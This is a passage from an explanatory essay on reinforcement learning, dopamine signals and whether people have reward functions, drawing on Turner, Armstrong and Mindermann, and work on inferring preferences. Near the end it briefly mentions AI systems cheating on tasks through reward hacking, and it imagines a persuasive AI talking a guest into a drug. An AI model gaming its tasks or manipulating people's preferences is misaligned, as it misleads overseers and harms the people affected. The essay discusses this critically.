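This difference is hard to see in bandit tasks, because each choice leads to one reward and nothing afterwards. The return therefore equals the reward, so a policy learner seems to need only rewards. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that psychologists' reliance on bandit tasks has encouraged the belief that policy learning does not involve value.

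Fox and Loewenstein are right that the learner has to take later consequences into account, but calling a single observed return a representation of value uses the term too loosely. Value is the return the learner should expect on average, and a single return is only one sample of it. Some policy-learning methods don't add up the return at all. They keep a fading trace of recent actions, and each reward strengthens the actions whose traces remain. Fox and Loewenstein mention these methods, and reply that one could calculate value from the quantities the methods store. But that doesn't show that an animal's brain does the calculation.

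More usefully, they argue that the two kinds of learner hold values at different times. A learner that stores values, such as a temporal-difference learner, keeps them between decisions and uses them to guide the next choice. REINFORCE holds an estimate of value only briefly, after the outcomes are known. Finding no stored values while an animal is choosing therefore does not show that it learns without estimating value. REINFORCE also has to remember a whole sequence of actions and outcomes before it can learn, while a temporal-difference learner can update after each step.

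Policy learning also needs a common currency. The return is a sum of rewards, so the queue's discomfort and the concert's pleasure have to be on the same scale before a learner can add them. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that anyone who wants to eliminate value should question RL's goal of maximising a discounted sum of rewards before questioning its method for reaching that goal.

### What dopamine signals

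According to the standard account, dopamine carries the reward prediction error that trains stored values. Policy learning can use the same signal. In the actor-critic model, a critic learns how good each state is and computes prediction errors, which an actor uses to adjust its tendency to choose each action. Evidence that dopamine cells carry a prediction error therefore doesn't show that the brain stores a value for each action.

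In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning, rather than signaling reward prediction errors. In their theory, an animal learns mainly by looking back from a meaningful event, such as food, to what came before it. Suppose a bell rings 100 times a week, food follows ten of the rings, and food never comes without a bell. An animal looking back from the food would find that a ring came before it every time, even though only 10% of rings lead to food. That makes the bell a good candidate for the food's cause, as long as bells are rare at other times.

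In one test, mice received sugar water at unpredictable times. A simple prediction-error model implies that the dopamine response should be large from the start, because the mice could not predict the reward. Instead, the response grew with experience, as the causal theory predicts. A defender of the standard account could answer that the mice first had to learn to recognise the delivery of sugar water.

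Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues reported stronger evidence against the causal theory in 2025. They trained mice to expect a reward after an odour, then added extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice's dopamine response to the odour shrank. When a different odour signalled the extra rewards, the response stayed the same. The causal theory failed to predict this difference, but temporal-difference learning can explain it if the learner also assigns a value to the wait between trials.

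Suppose the odour has a value of 0.8, the wait has a value of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. When the odour appears, the prediction error is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.62. If unannounced rewards raise the value of the wait to 0.4, the error falls to 0.32. This explanation depends on what counts as a state. The modeller decides that, so a defender of RL has some freedom to find a description that works.

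Other evidence for the causal theory comes from Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues, who found that mice needed far fewer pairings of a cue and a reward when the rewards were further apart, and that dopamine responses to the cue developed correspondingly faster. A delta rule with a fixed learning rate doesn't predict this. But the brain could still learn from prediction errors at a rate that varies, so the finding is stronger evidence against the standard equations than against the general idea.

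Dopamine signals that have little to do with reward pose another challenge. In a 2025 study, Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a cloud of tones. Dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum, a region toward the back, behaved like an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and the action expected in that situation. The error is large when an action is unusual and shrinks as the action becomes routine, whether or not it is rewarded. By manipulating the signal, the researchers found that it strengthened the association between a sound and a movement.

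The habit process in Collins's model needs this quantity. It strengthens the tendency to press a key by α(1 − H), where 1 − H is the difference between pressing the key (1) and the existing tendency to press it (H). *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* (Collingwood, 2025) extended the idea to movements that unfold over time and fitted the resulting model to the dopamine recordings from Greenstreet and colleagues' mice. Action prediction errors accounted for the recordings better than reward prediction errors did. Because the thesis uses the same recordings as the original study, it strengthens the interpretation of those data but is not an independent replication.

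Researchers can therefore no longer assume that dopamine-dependent learning is learning about value. But Greenstreet and colleagues still found a role for reward prediction errors. In their simulations and experiments, action prediction errors could not support learning from reward by themselves, because they would strengthen a bad action as readily as a good one. They helped only when the circuits that carry reward prediction errors had already led the mouse toward the right response.

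## What it would mean for a person to have a reward function

The phrase "reward function" has at least four meanings, so neuroscientists could work out exactly what dopamine does and still disagree about whether people have one. It can mean a rule that makes someone's behaviour look like reward maximisation, a summary of their preferences, a brain signal that trains behaviour, or what the person is ultimately trying to achieve.

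Suppose a guest at a party refuses a drug that they know would be intensely pleasurable. Whether this is a counterexample to the idea that people maximise reward depends on what "reward" means.

### A rule that fits any behaviour

Give the guest a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for accepting, and refusing maximises reward. If the guest had accepted, we could have assigned the rewards the other way round. The same recipe works for a whole life:

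R(s, a) = 1 if the person does a in situation s, and 0 otherwise

If the guest accepts on some nights and not others, a reward function can still fit those choices if the situation includes the date. If the guest decides at random, giving both actions equal reward makes any mixture of them optimal. Even a stone has a reward function in this sense, with a reward of 1 for staying where it is, so we learn nothing about a person from being told that they have one.

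*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which defends reward maximisation, acknowledges that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but its hypothesis is intended to be much stronger. It proposes that maximising even a simple reward in a complicated world would produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about the location.

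The recipe is uninformative because it needs a complete list of what the person does before it can assign any rewards. A useful reward function would be much simpler than the behaviour and would predict new choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest reward function that fits the behaviour doesn't solve the problem.

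They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Each row of this table explains why the guest refuses.

| What is rewarding to the guest | How the guest chooses |
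|---|---|
| Health and self-control, more than pleasure | Sensibly, with ordinary human biases |
| Pleasure above everything else | Too timidly to act on it at parties |
| Refusing (1) rather than accepting (0) | By taking the largest immediate reward |
| Nothing at all | By refusing, whatever the rewards |
| The exact opposite of the first row | By always picking the worst option |

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the guest doesn't help either, since "I don't want it" is more behaviour that a planner can explain.

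Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. Any such program also generates the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. The third and fourth rows need only a few more lines than that description. The last row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of the rewards and then reverses it again in the planner.

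The sensible explanation in the first row is probably longer than the absurd ones in the third and fourth, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was a single character.

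People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from observation alone. For example, most people would assume that a calm choice reflects someone's wants better than a panicked one. We need assumptions like this to treat the guest's refusal as evidence of what they want.

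*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem to having two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist could use either theory, but a friend who wants what is best for the guest has to decide whether to encourage them to accept, and the first two rows of the table imply opposite answers.

### Preferences that rewards can summarise

In a more demanding sense, a person has a reward function if their preferences are orderly enough for one to summarise them. Bowling and colleagues considered preferences between histories, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. They showed that a reward function can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

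| Condition | What it requires | How the guest could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the guest prefers one or is indifferent | The guest can't compare a night of bliss with a record of sobriety |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | The guest prefers a sober party to the drug, the drug to staying home, and staying home to a sober party |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two prospects doesn't change which is better | The guest accepts risk only up to a fixed limit |
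| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | The guest won't accept any risk of breaking a promise, whatever the possible gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures can weaken the preference between them but can't reverse it | The guest would accept the drug, but not after promising to stay sober |

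The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that a single number, its utility, can represent how good each complete history is. The fifth, which Bowling and colleagues added, allows that number to break up into a reward for each step:

utility of (step, then the rest) = reward for the step + γ(step) × utility of the rest

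The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. The result has a computer-checked proof, so any remaining dispute is about whether people's goals meet the conditions.

A person with complete preferences can still be indifferent between two options, which means valuing them equally. If the guest were indifferent between bliss and sobriety, they should prefer a slightly better kind of bliss to sobriety. If they still have no preference, they don't value the two equally, and their preferences are incomplete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It also cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. A reward function can therefore at best approximate the preferences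 of people with such gaps.

A goal with a fixed limit can easily violate independence. Suppose the guest wants as much pleasure as possible but won't accept more than a 10% risk of addiction. The drug offers 10 units of pleasure with a 20% risk, so the guest prefers a sober evening with no pleasure and no risk. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the guest gets the evening they choose or has to stay sober anyway. Choosing the drug now brings an average of 5 units of pleasure and a 10% risk, which is within the limit, so the guest chooses it. The coin toss reversed the preference even though it added the same chance of a sober evening to both options. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity.

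A defender of the condition could say that the guest is inconsistent, because half the time the coin toss will leave them taking the risk they refused. That is a good argument about how the guest should choose, but it doesn't make the guest's actual preferences fit a reward function.

The promise is less of a problem because, if the guest remembers it, the memory can be part of the present state. Accepting the drug can then have a lower reward for someone who has promised not to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a reward function can express such preferences only if someone has carefully built the relevant history into the state. In principle, the state could contain the person's entire past. The first four conditions would then be enough, but the agent would need a complete memory to calculate its own rewards.

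People's choices fit these conditions badly. The shopper who switches to a mid-priced camera when an expensive one goes on display isn't choosing by a fixed ranking, and neither are people who prefer a less rewarding symbol because of what they learned it alongside. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals are distinct from how people pursue them, so irrational choices don't refute the reward hypothesis. The shopper, for example, could have orderly preferences but choose badly.

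The reply is correct about the theorem, but using it to explain people's choices requires separating their goals from their mistakes, and we can't do that from behaviour alone. One could instead treat the mid-priced camera displayed beside a more expensive one as a different outcome from the same camera displayed without it. That restores a consistent ranking, but if every change of context creates a new outcome, any behaviour will again fit such a ranking.

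Refusing the drug violates none of the five conditions. The guest may prefer health to pleasure in every comparison. The refusal would conflict with this kind of reward function only in combination with other choices, such as accepting the same drug when the host describes it differently.

### One number or several

Most people have many aims, and the guest's include pleasure, health and self-respect. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent these aims as a weighted combination. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that some reasonable ways of balancing aims don't match any set of weights.

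Suppose the guest has three options for the evening.

| Evening | Pleasure | Self-respect |
|---|---|---|
| Party with the drug | 10 | 0 |
| Staying home | 0 | 10 |
| Sober party | 4 | 4 |

If pleasure has a weight of w and self-respect a weight of 1 − w, the three evenings score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights make the sober party the best choice, even though a guest who wants a reasonable amount of both pleasure and self-respect would choose it.

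The example rules out a reward that is a weighted sum of the two scores, but not every reward that is a single number. If the reward is the smaller of the two scores, the sober party earns 4 and the others earn 0. Pay in the virtual zoo likewise depended on the smaller of two tallies. If the totals build up over time, the agent also has to keep track of each total, as in the homeostatic model.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent a person who ranks options first by one aim and uses a second only to break ties. Such a person violates continuity. The guest who would accept no risk of breaking a promise is an example, but it is doubtful that many people are like this. People may describe an aim as absolute and still accept small risks to it all the time. Someone who says that nothing could outweigh their family's safety will still drive the family to the beach.

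Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals have many separate drives. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They grant that part of the brain may represent something like a common currency, but say its exchange rate with each drive changes with context. A single reward function can allow for changes in bodily need, as with the rats and salt, but it is harder to reconcile with the unstable prices people put on pain.

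Their most practical argument is that an agent that stores only a total has to learn again when its priorities change. Suppose the guest becomes a parent and starts to care much more about health. If the guest has kept a separate record of how each kind of evening affects their health, they can revise their plans at once. This is a good reason to think people keep several quantities apart in memory, but they could still combine them into one number when they make a choice.

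### A signal that trains behaviour

Reward can also mean a signal in the brain that makes some behaviour more likely in future, as some dopamine signals may. In this sense the guest can have a reward function and still refuse the drug, because a training signal changes behaviour only in response to what has already happened.

REINFORCE, the policy-learning method from the concert ticket example, shows this. Suppose a learner accepts drugs 12% of the time, which corresponds to a tendency θ of −2. If it refuses and refusing brings no reward, θ stays at −2, however rewarding the drug would have been. If it accepts and the return is 50, a learning rate of 0.1 raises θ by 0.1 × 50 × 0.88, or 4.4. The chance of accepting next time is then about 92%. The drug's reward can therefore train the learner very effectively, but only after the learner takes the drug.

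*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) explains why RL agents in real life are not certain to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, though textbooks often describe them as if they were. The guarantee holds for methods that consider every state and calculate its value from the values of the states it leads to. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world is worth 1,000 and is ten steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to get it is worth about 349 now, so an agent using such a method will set off if staying at home is worth 50. People don't explore every possibility in this way, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon die.

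### What the person aims at

The remaining meaning of "reward function" is what a person wants for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx describes two conflicting demands on reward. It should be simple enough to match signals that people are born with, so that it can train them, and it should also be what an agent is ultimately trying to get. The guest's training signal may meet the first demand but not the second.

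Turner argues that training on reward doesn't generally produce an agent that wants reward. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers a signal that strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, making them more likely to recur. These may have included "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". The signal strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Someone who had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would become more of a reward seeker. Turner therefore proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't suggest something anyone would want.

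Turner argues that training need not produce agents that seek reward, even though it favours whatever earns the most reward, because it favours agents that seek the causes of reward just as strongly. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who use contraception.

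On this view, the guest refuses because they already care about other things, such as their friends or their dog, and can foresee that taking the drug would train them, through their own training signal, to care about the drug instead.

But the refusal alone can't show this, because someone who cared only about lifetime reward might also refuse. Suppose the drug gives 100 units of reward tonight, and the addiction takes away 8 units every day after that. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the discounted future loss is 72, so the guest should accept. With a factor of 0.95, it is 152, so the guest should refuse. A reader commenting on a later essay by Turner made the related point that drugs badly damage a person's abilities.

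A better test would be a drug that gave lasting pleasure with no side effects and left the guest's life otherwise unchanged. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Someone who turned down the harmless drug to spend the evening with friends would not be a reward optimizer by this definition. However, Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. If so, people want pleasure for itself, at least to some extent. Pleasure may also differ from the training signal, as incentive salience theory implies by separating "liking" from "wanting". A person could then seek pleasure without seeking the signal.

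Turner's argument has a more serious limit when applied to people. In 2023 Turner added that it covers only model-free policy learning, such as REINFORCE, and people also plan. But they can plan in two ways. The guest might predict the reward signal that would follow each choice and pick the choice with the strongest signal. Or the guest might imagine life after taking the drug and judge it by the standards they have now. Suppose they expect a signal of 100 from the drug but give a life organised around the drug a score of −20. The first kind of planner would take the drug and the second would refuse it. Both use a reward function to plan, but only the first aims at the signal, so the fact that people plan doesn't show that they seek reward.

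The type of learning doesn't settle the question either. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) describes a dispute between Turner and the writer Gwern, who argues that a broad range of RL algorithms do treat reward as the target. For instance, a model-free method might train a system with an internal planner that could aim at reward. We would have to examine the trained system to find out whether it does.

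*Two notions of a goal* (2025) offers a compromise by distinguishing target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which the agent uses to judge how valuable states are. Eating ice cream might be a target state, and the value that a reward signal conveys would be the success metric. On this account, Turner is right that people rarely pursue reward itself, but wrong to treat reward as only a force that shapes them.

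The compromise rests on two arguments. The first is that people keep learning throughout their lives, so they have to weigh pursuing what they already want against finding out whether something else would be better, which seems to require a common measure of success. The second is that brains appear to contain such a measure. Neither argument is conclusive. An agent can explore by choosing at random now and then, as the softmax rule does, without weighing the value of exploring against anything else. The neural evidence for a common measure is strongest for choices between a few drinks.

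Some critics think recent AI systems have refuted Turner by learning to cheat on their tasks. In a 2025 essay on "reward hacking", Turner answers that exploiting a badly specified task is different from valuing the reward signal. The distinction is sound. A student who copies exam answers wants a good grade, but we can't tell from the cheating whether they want the burst of dopamine that may come with it.

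### Inferring what people value

These distinctions matter in practice because AI developers often try to infer a reward function from people's actions or from which options people rate more highly. Developers could draw many different conclusions from the guest's refusal, depending largely on how they assume choices relate to rewards.

In one common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their answers. Developers used to assume that people preferred the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, it is

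regret = best return possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best return possible from the end)

In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash. The other starts with the car about to crash and shows it escaping with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of -100 and a scrape has a reward of -5.

| | Reward during the clip | Best return from the start | Best return from the end | Regret |
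|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of rewards favours the car that is about to crash, while regret favours the one that escapes. When Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between clips from a simple grid-world task, regret predicted those preferences better than summed reward did. The reward functions they inferred with the regret model also led to behaviour that fitted people's interests better. The older method could go wrong in the same way with a clip of the guest enjoying the drug, because the pleasure comes during the clip and the harm comes later.

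Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret would reveal a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proof assumes that regret produces people's preferences. It also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, called resource rationality, that people's mistakes mostly come from making sensible use of limited time and attention. An observer could then give more weight to a choice the guest had thought about for weeks than to one made at three in the morning. The assumption also makes it very unlikely that someone always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea but thought it would be extremely difficult to carry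 out. They also thought that explaining biases as efficient in our ancestors' environment would wrongly equate people's goals with evolution's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a reward function is the right thing to look for. They complain that AI researchers confuse desires, goals, learning signals and steps towards a goal by calling them all "reward". They propose describing a decision in three stages instead. First, the guest evaluates the drug separately for pleasure, health and loyalty to friends. The guest then tries to weigh these against one another, which may produce a complete ranking of the options or one with gaps. Finally, the guest chooses using whatever ranking there is. This describes someone torn between aims better than a single number does, and it records why the guest refused. But it has more parts to infer from the same behaviour, so it needs even stronger assumptions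 or other evidence, such as the reasons people give.

All these methods assume that the person's values exist before anyone measures them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, and that preferences differ in how general they are and how far ahead they look. The guest may crave the drug tonight and still want to be sober this year, and it is unclear which desire should count. If the only test is whether a system satisfies expressed preferences, one that respects people's choices can look the same as one that changes what they want. Suppose a persuasive AI system talks the guest into trying the drug. A week later the guest may rate the drug very highly, and the developers would take the rating as a sign that the system had satisfied the guest's preferences.
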